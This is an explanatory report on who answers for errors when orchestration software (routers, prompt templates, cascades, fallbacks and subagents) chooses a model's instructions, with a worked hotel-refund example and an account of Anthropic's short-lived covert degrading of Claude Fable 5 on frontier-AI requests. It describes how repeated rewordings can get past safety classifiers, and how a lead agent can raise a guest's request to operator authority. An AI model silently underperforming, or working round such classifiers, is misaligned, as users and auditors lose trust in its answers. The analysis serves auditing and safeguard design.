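# Accountability and auditing when an orchestration layer chooses an AI model's instructions

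## What is an orchestration layer, and who runs each part of it?

An orchestration layer is the software between the users of an AI product and the AI models that write its answers. When someone types a question into a shop's chat window, this software usually selects a model, assembles the instructions that go with the question, and processes the response. It often adds documents or tools too. If a filter blocks the request, or the chosen model is unavailable or too costly, the software may send the request to a second model, a step called a fallback.

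Several companies usually share this work. One trains the model, another may run the software that selects the instructions, and a business such as a hotel or a bank puts its name on the product. Each can write part of the instructions, but usually none can read everything the others wrote. This makes accountability and auditing difficult, even when each piece of software is fairly simple.

### The parts

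A model here is a large language model, a program trained to produce text in response to text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Training will rarely have covered a particular hotel's refund rules, so the context has to include them.

Much of that context is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a standing instruction to avoid content about real public figures, followed by a user who asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. If the model gives the standing instruction priority, it should refuse. System prompts also come in layers. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), "system" messages come only from OpenAI, and the company that builds an application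 writes "developer" messages beneath them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "system prompt" for the text that the customer normally writes. OpenAI's system messages and the text from Anthropic's customers are both system prompts in the ordinary sense, but different parties write them.

Most companies produce that text from prompt templates, which are stored texts with blanks for details like a guest's name or arrival date. Software fills in the blanks for each request. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a component that compiles the final prompt from the task, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the descriptions of available tools. For each call, that design records the prompt's identity and version, along with the "rendered" input, which is the finished text sent to the model. It is useful to distinguish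 the template from the rendered input because a template can look harmless even when the text inserted into it is not.

The router is the part of the orchestration layer that decides which model, and often which prompt, handles a request. Microsoft sells one that analyses the system message, the user's message, the tool definitions and the conversation history, estimates how hard the request is, and forwards it to one of a pool of models. Customers can set it to favour lower cost or higher quality. The open-source router that vLLM (2026) released in January goes further, with a plugin that injects custom instructions for each routing decision, so the instructions can change from one question to the next without anyone editing a prompt.

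None of this requires a large company. Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development*, from about 2024, describes a prototype chatbot for product advice that passed each question through guardrails, routing, retrieval and synthesis. The routing step matched the question to a model "with a custom set of instructions and tools". The organisation's three routers were right on roughly 85 to 90 percent of its test questions.

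An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. The model requests a tool, a program runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again, until it produces a final message. Engineers call the system around the model a harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts prompts, tools, control flow, model settings and routing rules as harness. A subagent is an agent that gets its task and instructions from another agent. In Claude Code, a coding product, Anthropic gives each subagent its own system prompt, tools and permissions, and only a summary of the subagent's work goes back to the main conversation. A person can define a subagent in advance, but the main agent writes the task, so part of what the subagent receives may have no human author.

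### The companies

The model developer trains a model and offers it to others. The integrator is a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The platform operator runs routing or agent software between the developer and the integrator. The user is whoever types the question.

One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and runs ChatGPT, and it notes that it is sometimes also the application developer in its own products. Anthropic assigns roles by position in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt counts as an "operator", its word for a customer who builds on the model. The same rule applies to software, so a Claude model that sends instructions to subagents is their operator or user. Operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies also take on responsibility for appropriate use of the model on their platforms. This addresses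 part of the accountability problem by contract, on terms that Anthropic wrote.

The term "deployer" has more than one meaning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the company that adapts a model to a particular use, which is roughly the integrator. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, and a provider is one that places a model or system on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name.

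What each party knows matters more. Reed and colleagues describe developers as understanding their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. The companies that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically able, but they work closest to where harm occurs. Professional users know their own business but may not know about faults further up the chain. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that no single actor has a complete view of such a system's behaviour or risk.

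### A wrong answer about a refund

In an invented example, a hotel company runs a chat assistant on its website. Its policy lets guests cancel for a full refund up to 48 hours before arrival, except on non-refundable bookings. The hotel's staff wrote two templates about refunds. The long one contains the rule and the exception, while the short one, meant for easy questions, contains only the rule.

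The model developer supplies a large model and a small, cheaper one. A platform operator runs the router and adds its own line to every request, asking for a friendly answer of no more than three sentences. A guest with a non-refundable booking for next week asks whether he can still cancel and get a refund.

1. The guest chooses the words of the question. Every company in the chain can see them. He can see nothing of what happens next until the reply appears.
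2. The hotel's website attaches his booking record and sends everything to the platform operator. The hotel decided what to attach, and both companies can see it. The record marks the booking as non-refundable only by a rate code, "NR".
3. The router classes the question as easy and selects the small model and the short template. The platform operator's software makes this choice, within any limits that the hotel has set. The operator can see the choice; the hotel can see it only if the operator reports it.
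4. The operator's software fills in the template, adds the line about friendly answers and sends the finished text to the developer. The hotel wrote most of the words, and the operator decided how to put them together. The operator and the developer can see the result, while the hotel may never have looked at its own template in this form.
5. The developer may add standing instructions of its own, visible to the developer alone. Then the small model generates a reply.
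6. The operator runs a filter for offensive content, finds none, and returns the reply. The hotel's website displays it: yes, he can cancel for a full refund up to 48 hours before arrival.

The guest cancels, and the hotel keeps his money.

The blind spots in this sequence are common. OpenAI acknowledges that companies building on its models may not know that its system messages exist, and that users may not know about either those messages or the companies' own instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users who build their own customised assistants can neither inspect nor change the platform and developer instructions above theirs. Some operators disclose part of the routing decision; Microsoft, for example, names the selected model in every response. With a field like that, the hotel could learn that the small model had answered, but not which template was used.

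The short template was defective, but it did no harm as long as the router sent questions about non-refundable bookings elsewhere. The router's choice would also have been harmless if both templates had been complete. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluations miss this sort of failure when they test components one at a time. In their hypothetical case, an employee writes to a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combined material as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report. Testing the chatbot's model alone would not have revealed the problem.

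### The inputs and their owners

The steps above reduce to a list of inputs. Write the output as

y = f(M, D, P, H, G, R, T, S, ε)

where y is the reply and f stands for the whole process of generating it. The other letters are the inputs, and each has an owner.

| Input | In the hotel's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| M, model version | The small model, as it stood that day | The developer makes and retires versions; the operator's router picks one; the hotel may be able to restrict the choice |
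| D, developer's instructions | Standing rules, perhaps a system message | The developer |
| P, platform operator's instructions | The line asking for a short, friendly answer | The platform operator |
| H, integrator's instructions | The short refund template, filled in | The hotel wrote it; the router selected it |
| G, user's messages | The question about cancelling | The guest |
| R, retrieved documents | The booking record with its "NR" code | The hotel |
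| T, tools and their results | None in this exchange | The hotel or the operator, whichever connects them |
| S, settings | Length limit, degree of randomness, reasoning mode | The operator, and the hotel where the operator allows it |
| ε, chance | The random draw of each word | Nobody |

Chance is on the list because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random. If the guest had asked the same question a minute later, the reply might have been different.

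*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the instructions should take up four separate letters, even though the model receives them as one long text. The researchers tested six commercial models with 50 demographic groups, placing the same demographic information in either the system prompt or the user's message. They then had the models describe people and rank them for scarce resources. Placing the information in the system prompt produced more biased descriptions in all six models, and the gap grew with model size. The same words can therefore produce a different result depending on who supplies them and in which layer.

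f also does not work like a rulebook. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what these instructions reliably achieve. The full refund template would have made a correct answer more likely but could not have guaranteed one.

The formula's inputs also do not vary independently, because the router computes M, H and often S from G. AIBrix's *vLLM Semantic Router* documents a request path in which a single routing decision replaces the model's name, injects a system prompt and optionally switches on a slower reasoning mode. The router can base this decision partly on a phrase such as "think step by step" in the user's message. If the guest had phrased his question differently, he might have been given a different model with different instructions, and he would have had no way of knowing.

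Owners also change their inputs after launch. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that Microsoft added new OpenAI and Anthropic models to its router's pool and dropped four older ones. Customers on the default configuration received the new pool without redeploying, but those who had restricted the router to a chosen set of models did not. Customers could therefore partly control M by setting that restriction.

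### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

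If the hotel keeps only the chat transcript, an auditor can find the wrong sentence and the time it appeared. But the system isn't auditable, because the transcript doesn't record the router's choice. If the platform operator logs every decision but no guest, court or regulator can make it explain them, the operator can audit the system but isn't accountable to anyone. Chaturvedi and colleagues cover this second gap better, because they follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, with consequences for the actor.

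*Auditable Agents* centrally claims that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition as the paper defines accountability, but too strong if accountability has its everyday sense of making someone pay. A tribunal could order the hotel to refund the guest without knowing about the router. But the hotel would then have little evidence to show the platform operator if it wanted to share the cost, and the next guest with an "NR" booking might well get the same reply. The evidence is also scattered. As Nian and colleagues observe, there may be no single party that holds the complete trace, the linked record of every step behind one output. Here the hotel has the templates and the transcript, the operator has the routing decision, and the developer has the model version and any text it added.

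The refund case raises two questions, and answering one need not settle the other. The first is who should answer for the error: the hotel that wrote the short template, the operator whose router selected it, or the developer whose small model missed the "NR" code. The second is what evidence would show the error's cause. At a minimum, someone would have to find out whether the small model would have answered correctly with the full template, and whether the large model would have done so with the short one.

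## How does an orchestration layer choose a model and its instructions?

The hotel's router chose the small model and the short template before any model had read the guest's question. Engineers can build such a router in several ways, and an auditor needs to know which one they used, because a choice based on a written rule needs a different explanation from one based on a statistical estimate or on a rating that other customers' feedback changed last week.

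### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

The simplest router is a handwritten list of rules. Long documents go to a model that accepts long inputs, and paying customers get a better model than free ones. Fallbacks usually work this way too. Anyone who has the rules and the request can work out where the request went. But simple rules can't measure difficulty well. For example, "Can I still cancel and get a refund?" is a short question in plain English, but the right answer depends on a two-letter rate code.

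A trained classifier estimates a query's difficulty directly. RouteLLM, a 2024 research project, is the standard early example. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training classifiers to route between two models based on query difficulty. RouteLLM's developers used records of people choosing between pairs of answers. From such records, a classifier can learn which kinds of question a strong model answers noticeably better, then estimate the probability that it will do so for each new question. The operator needs a threshold to turn that probability into a decision.

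Suppose the router estimates a 0.83 chance that the small model will answer the guest adequately. The operator has set the software to use the small model whenever the estimate is at least 0.80, so the question goes there. With a threshold of 0.85, the same question and estimate would have led the software to use the large model. "The router classed the question as easy" therefore only partly explains the reply. The explanation also has to include the threshold, which somebody at the operator or the hotel entered in a settings file.

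That number has a commercial meaning. Liu and colleagues state the selection problem as finding the model with the highest value of Quality − λ × Cost, where λ is the weight the operator puts on cost. Let quality be the chance p of an adequate answer, and suppose for simplicity that the large model always gives one and costs one unit more. The small model then wins when

p ≥ 1 − λ

A λ of 0.20 produces the threshold of 0.80, and a λ of 0.15 produces 0.85. If the estimates are accurate, a company that chooses 0.80 accepts up to a one-in-five chance of an inadequate answer on any question it sends to the small model. That risk may be sensible for questions about breakfast but is rather high for questions about refunds, and a single threshold applies to both. Customers who set Microsoft's router to favour lower cost are probably making a similar choice without seeing the number.

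### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade postpones the decision until there is an answer to look at. In AutoMix, one of thirteen selection methods that vLLM Semantic Router supports, the cheapest model answers first and then estimates the quality of its own answer. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the software returns the answer. Otherwise the next model up tries. With two models, the expected cost of a question is

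C₁ + (1 − q) × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the small and large models and q is the chance that the first answer passes. If the small model costs 1 cent, the large one costs 10 cents and 70 percent of first answers pass, the average is 4 cents. If the operator tightens the check so that only 40 percent pass, the average rises to 7 cents. The operator saves money by being lenient.

The self-check is the weak point. In the refund case, the small model overlooked "NR" when it wrote the reply. It would have checked that reply using the same short template, which doesn't contain the exception, so it would probably have approved its own mistake. A cascade also gives a reply a more complicated history. A guest who receives the large model's answer can't tell that the software first rejected a small model's draft.

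### Rules over several signals

vLLM Semantic Router combines hand-written rules with trained classifiers. In their June 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues set out the path of a request: the software computes signals, uses them to select a decision, picks a model from the decision's list, and applies whatever extra processing the operator has attached to that decision.

A signal is a named test on the request that returns a yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. There are thirteen types. Tests for keywords, language, length and the user's permissions take less than a millisecond. Tests for topic, difficulty or attempted manipulation use small neural networks and take roughly 10 to 120 milliseconds. To save time, the software runs only the types of test that at least one rule refers to.

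For the difficulty signal, the operator supplies a list of hard example questions and a list of easy ones. The software converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), finds the closest example on each list, and subtracts:

δ = similarity to the closest hard example − similarity to the closest easy example

The question counts as hard if δ is above a margin θ, easy if δ is below −θ, and medium otherwise. If the guest's question scores 0.52 against the closest hard example and 0.71 against the closest easy one, δ is 0.52 − 0.71 = −0.19, so with a margin of 0.10 the question counts as easy. Whoever chose the examples has in effect defined "easy". If the easy list contains "What is your cancellation policy?", many refund questions will score as similar to it.

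Next come the decisions, which join signals with AND, OR and NOT. For the hotel, the operator might write these two:

| Decision | Priority | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable booking | 200 | Topic is refunds AND keyword "non-refundable" | Large model, long template |
| Simple refund question | 100 | Topic is refunds AND NOT hard | Small model, short template |

The guest never typed "non-refundable", and his booking record contains only "NR", so the first condition fails. The second holds, and he gets the small model with the short template. Liu and colleagues show that rules of this form can express any routing policy over the yes-or-no signals, but that doesn't help this guest, because none of the operator's signals identifies a non-refundable booking.

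When several decisions match, the software picks one according to a line in the operator's settings file, so changing that line can change which model answers. Under the priority setting, the default for production use, it picks the decision with the highest priority. Under the confidence setting, it averages the confidence of each decision's satisfied conditions and picks the decision with the highest average. For example, a decision with priority 200 might match on three signals with confidences of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.72, while one with priority 100 matches on two, at 0.99 and 0.98. The averages are 0.85 and 0.985, so the software picks the first decision under the priority setting and the second under the confidence setting.

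A decision may list several candidate models, and some methods of choosing among them can give different results for identical requests. One method keeps a rating for each model, updates the ratings from users' feedback, and draws a model at random in proportion to its expected win rate. Another picks whichever model has been responding fastest. So chance can affect the choice of model as well as the wording of the answer, and the same request may go to a different model a day later even though nobody has changed a setting.

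Liu and colleagues present the signals as interpretable by construction, since each has a readable name and its own method of computation. An auditor can indeed follow the path through the rules, seeing that the refund question matched "easy" and which rule that triggered. The readable name doesn't explain why the vectors put this question so close to the easy examples, which is harder to determine.

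### Assembling the instructions

The extra processing in vLLM Semantic Router includes most of the steps in assembling a prompt, and it runs in a fixed order. The router first looks for a canned response, then for a cached answer. If it finds neither, it adds retrieved documents and memories, then the system prompt.

The first two steps can produce a reply without running a model. A canned response has the same format as a model's reply, so the format doesn't show which it is. A cached answer is one that a model gave to an earlier, sufficiently similar question. Suppose that an hour ago, a guest with a refundable booking asked about cancelling. If the operator's cache doesn't separate guests by rate code, the guest with the "NR" booking could receive the same answer, which was correct for the first guest. The instructions that led to the reply would then be the ones the model received with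 the first guest's request.

The system prompt step has two modes. "Insert" places the decision's text before any system message in the request, and "replace" substitutes the decision's text for the whole message. If the hotel sent its own carefully reviewed instructions and the operator used "replace", the model would receive none of them.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examines 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, merged from four collections of leaked and reconstructed prompts. Most of the text specifies operations, such as how to use tools and format output, rather than values or refusals. Leaked prompts may be incomplete or wrong, but a matched comparison with prompts that vendors had published supported the finding. *AISPA* (2026) points to growing evidence that developers sometimes write system prompts that put engagement ahead of users' safety, which is compatible with most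 of the text being operational. Purely operational instructions can also harm users, as the hotel's short template did when it cost a guest his money.

Retrieval adds text that the integrator may never have reviewed as an instruction. Usually the software searches a collection of documents and inserts the passages that best match the question. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes a stricter design for an assistant that answers questions about 25 listed Korean companies. The software identifies which company the question is about, then selects a small, fixed number of approved statements about that company, each linked to a source document. The prompt stays short, and code determines which statements may enter it.

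Memory retrieves text from earlier conversations. vLLM Semantic Router stores raw exchanges rather than summaries. Before inserting any, it filters out unsafe patterns, gives older material less weight, removes near-duplicates and trims the rest to a size limit. A remark that a user made weeks ago can therefore affect today's reply, depending partly on how much other text has to fit within the limit.

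The model's instructions also include text about its tools. The software normally describes what each tool does and when to use it, and the model relies on this description to decide whether to call the tool. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their skill descriptions, task prompts and AGENTS.md files (standing notes for coding agents) to keep the context from becoming bloated. Different people often maintain these pieces, and a change to a tool description can alter a model's behaviour even if the file called "system prompt" hasn't changed.

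### Instructions that software writes

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program generates variations of a prompt, tries them on a set of test questions, scores the results and keeps the best version. DSPy, a framework that Ahn and Kim cite, treats a chain of model calls as a program that engineers can test and optimise in this way. People still choose the test questions and the scoring method, and those choices give them much of the control they used to have through wording the prompt. If only two of the hotel's 200 test questions involved non-refundable bookings, an optimiser that rewarded short, accurate answers could drop the exception without any employee deciding to remove it, and the accuracy score would fall by at most one percent.

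A lead agent goes further, because it writes new instructions for each request. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans a research task, creates subagents to search in parallel and combines what they find. Early versions gave short instructions that were often vague enough for subagents to misinterpret the task or repeat each other's searches. Told to "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers learned that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The lead agent had written the faulty instructions itself, and faults like that are difficult to find afterwards.

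Liu and colleagues document a newer arrangement in which models' answers become part of other models' prompts. The operator sets the number of calls in each round, such as 32 and then 4. The software sends the question out 32 times, puts all the answers into a new prompt as numbered references, and sends that prompt out four times. A final call combines the four results. One reply therefore takes 37 calls, five of which use prompts made up largely of other models' writing. To save space, the operator can keep only the end of each earlier answer, but a caveat in an opening paragraph would then be cut before the next round.

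### Which instruction takes precedence?

The assembled text may contain conflicts, so developers train their models to rank the sources. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its ranking, called the chain of command, which gives each policy and instruction an authority level. The model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. Developers and users can't override the hard rules, so the model should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb. Defaults apply until somebody changes them. For example, a user can ask the model to roast him, despite a default against abuse. The model may adjust its tone from context, but some defaults, including truthfulness, change only with an explicit instruction.

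In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It kept an updated chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new edition also covers how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

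Anthropic's constitution for Claude names Anthropic, operators and users as the parties whose instructions count, with Anthropic usually trusted most and users least. The order isn't strict. For instance, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests.

Another AI may also give the instructions. Under Anthropic's rule that position determines the role, a lead agent's instructions to its subagents carry an operator's or user's authority, and the lead agent should treat what the subagents send back as information to weigh rather than as a command. OpenAI's 2025 edition similarly gave tool outputs no authority by default. These rules are sensible, but a lead agent can still give a request more authority than it had when it arrived. Suppose a guest writes "please waive my cancellation fee" in an email, and a lead agent carelessly turns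 this into a task for a subagent: "Waive the fee for this booking." The subagent then receives the guest's request, which had little authority, as an instruction from its operator.

Both rankings also lack a separate place for a platform operator. In the refund case, the operator's line about short, friendly answers and the hotel's template would normally reach the model together, as developer instructions in OpenAI's scheme or as an operator's system prompt in Anthropic's. If the three-sentence limit left no room for the exception about non-refundable bookings, the ranking wouldn't show which company's text should take priority.

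Models also follow the rankings imperfectly. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI reads the results as a real and broad improvement over time, but acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. It gives reasons to expect some gap to persist: training can lag behind changes to the document, and no training process covers every situation.

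A ranking of instructions governs how a model should behave, but it doesn't settle who is legally responsible for the result. The hotel's instructions outrank the guest's, but that alone doesn't make the hotel liable or excuse it. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which also includes features such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that responsibility for outputs is distributed across users, developers, institutions and societies. This is plausible as ethics, but less useful to a guest who wants to know where to send his claim. Much of the paper's advice is also for users who write their own prompts, and the guest wrote only one sentence of his.

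### How much hidden instructions change the output

*Position is Power*, which compares demographic details placed in system prompts with those placed in users' messages, gives a sense of scale. Neumann and colleagues told a model that it was talking to a member of one of 50 demographic groups and asked it to describe all 50. Repeating this for every group gives 2,500 descriptions per model in each condition. They set the models' randomness to zero, so chance is unlikely to explain large differences.

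A separate program then scored each description for negative sentiment. For each described group j, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all audiences i:

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the negative sentiment when the model describes group j to audience i. If the model describes centrists the same way to everyone, B for centrists is zero. Averaging B over the 50 groups gives a bias score for each condition. The table shows the score with the identity in the system prompt minus the score with the identity in the user's message.

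| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

The paper's summary reports more bias from system prompts in all six models, but GPT-4o mini shows practically no difference. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but wrote a neutral paragraph about people in the middle of the political spectrum when the user's own message gave the same identity.

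In a second experiment, on decision-making, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios on topics such as healthcare and disaster response. The researchers measured how far these rankings differed from those the models gave with no identity stated. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, explicit identities changed the rankings more when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message. In an organ transplant scenario with a user identified as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the identity was in the user's message. When it was in the system prompt, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and switched to an imitation of Black vernacular speech.

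However, the comparison is flawed because the conditions differ in wording as well as position. In the system prompt, the researchers wrote "You are talking to" a member of the group and added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The user's message contained only "I am" and the identity. The added instruction may account for much of the gap, so the experiment doesn't establish that identical words have different effects in different places. It better supports the simpler claim that two sentences users can't see may change what a model writes about other people and whom it puts first. All six models date from 2024, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current models.

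A 2026 experiment by Ahn and Kim tested how reliably instructions prevent forbidden behavior. Their assistant was not supposed to recommend investments or expose its internal records to readers. They used the same model throughout and changed only how the rules were enforced. With prompt instructions alone, some forbidden recommendations and internal details reached the reader. None did when code checked each answer before release and substituted a safe one if necessary. A separate filter also stopped the violations, but it refused too much, giving useful answers in only 88 of 120 cases, while the built-in checks gave them in all 120. The test was small, and the researchers built the system that performed best. Still, the results suggest that the hotel could use a few lines of code to look for "NR" in the booking record before any promise of a refund goes out, whichever template the router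 has picked.

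## What has happened when models or instructions were changed without notice?

In five incidents between May 2025 and September 2026, many customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek got a different model, or a model with different instructions, from the one they thought they were using. They were in the same position as the invented guest in the refund case, who never learned that a small model with a short template had answered him. DeepSeek gave four days' notice by email, while users of xAI's chatbot got no warning.

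### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Fable 5's extra safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for risky topics. At launch, Anthropic handled flagged requests in two different ways.

If a classifier detected cybersecurity, biology or chemistry topics, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported in its launch post that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

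Requests about building frontier AI models got different treatment. Anthropic's examples included pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and chip design. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user would not know. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) preserves the original wording, which lists three possible methods:

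- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights that alters how the model responds.

In the formula for the hotel's reply, prompt modification changes the instructions or the user's message. The other two methods change the model but keep its name.

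Anthropic disclosed this policy in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The company estimated that the restriction would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic, but it would not tell users when the restriction applied to them.

Critics discovered the policy by reading the card, which was much easier than detecting a weakened answer would have been. Within hours of the release, the paragraph describing it was circulating on social media. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, shared a long excerpt that another writer, Jonathon Ready, had picked out.

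### Should a safeguard be visible?

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Neither point explains why Anthropic kept the restriction secret, and the company gave its reasons for the secrecy only after the backlash.

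Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that trigger the safeguard).

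The worry about probing is reasonable. Suppose that a classifier misses 5 percent of the reworded versions of a forbidden request. Someone who tries 20 rewordings then has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

of getting at least one past it, if the attempts are independent. When a notice appears each time the classifier fires, he also knows immediately which wording worked. Without notices, he has 20 answers and must work out which are any good.

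However, a well-funded AI company can do that fairly easily by running the code it receives and measuring whether training gets faster. A student with one small machine is more likely to conclude that her idea was bad. So secrecy may have been least effective against the developers Anthropic was most worried about.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued against the secrecy in Interconnects on the day of the release. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to use the cyber and biology filters, although he found them very sensitive. He objected to a company misleading its users, and called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used another classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly. The inconsistency made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position.

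Others objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic says its classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

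The estimate of 0.03 percent amounts to 300 requests in every million, but far more people had reason to doubt their answers. Anyone who worked on training infrastructure and got a disappointing reply had to wonder whether the model had failed or the safeguard had activated. Outsiders also couldn't check the estimate, because they couldn't see when the safeguard activated.

### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, apologizing and warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic would now send flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as it already did for cyber and biology requests. The change addressed Lambert's question about a classifier but not Howard's complaint.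 Willison welcomed the change, though he would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June, though the cover still bears the date 9 June. The changelog lists the sections that changed and records that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running under those safeguards. The original description of the safeguards is gone, so a reader can learn that Anthropic replaced it but can find the words "prompt modification" only in critics' quotations. This is better than a silent edit, but keeping both versions available would be better for an audit.

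The chapter on the model's welfare still refers to the old method, mentioning "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic tracked these failures as possible distress and reports that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress. For customers, the more practical problem would be that such failures look like ordinary mistakes.

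Users also couldn't tell from Anthropic's public explanation whether the hidden safeguard had affected an answer they received before the change. Someone who had asked for help with a training pipeline on 9 June could ask again, but the new answer wouldn't show whether the safeguard had affected the first.

The revised card describes what now happens when a classifier sends a request to fallback. This depends on how the customer reaches the model. The Messages API in the table is the interface that customers' own software uses to call Claude.

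| Route to the model | What happens to a flagged request | How Anthropic reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The most recent Opus model answers | A notice tells the user which model the query went to |
| Messages API, default setting | Anthropic blocks the request | The response contains a reason and a category |
| Messages API, with optional fallback | A designated second model answers | The response object records the fallback |
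| Some other Claude interfaces | The most recent Opus model answers, and customers can't change this | The software emits a session event |

A business that builds on the API can therefore choose between no answer and a weaker one, but its customers can't, and they see a notice only if the business writes one.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic suspended access on 12 June after a US export-control directive, for reasons unrelated to this dispute. The later Fable 5.1 has similar safeguards, although Anthropic designed them to allow some vulnerability discovery.

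### What fallback did to independent tests

The visible safeguards caused a different problem for people who measure models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several independent organisations struggled to establish which model they had tested, because they had requested Fable 5 but some of the answers came from Opus 4.8.

The organisations that tested Fable treated its fallback answers differently. Artificial Analysis, which tests models across many tasks, found fallback answers on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and counted those answers as Fable's. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, reported separate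 results for the tasks Fable completed alone.

| Test | Score with Opus's answers included | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9, first place | Only the blended score |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92%, counting refusals as failures |
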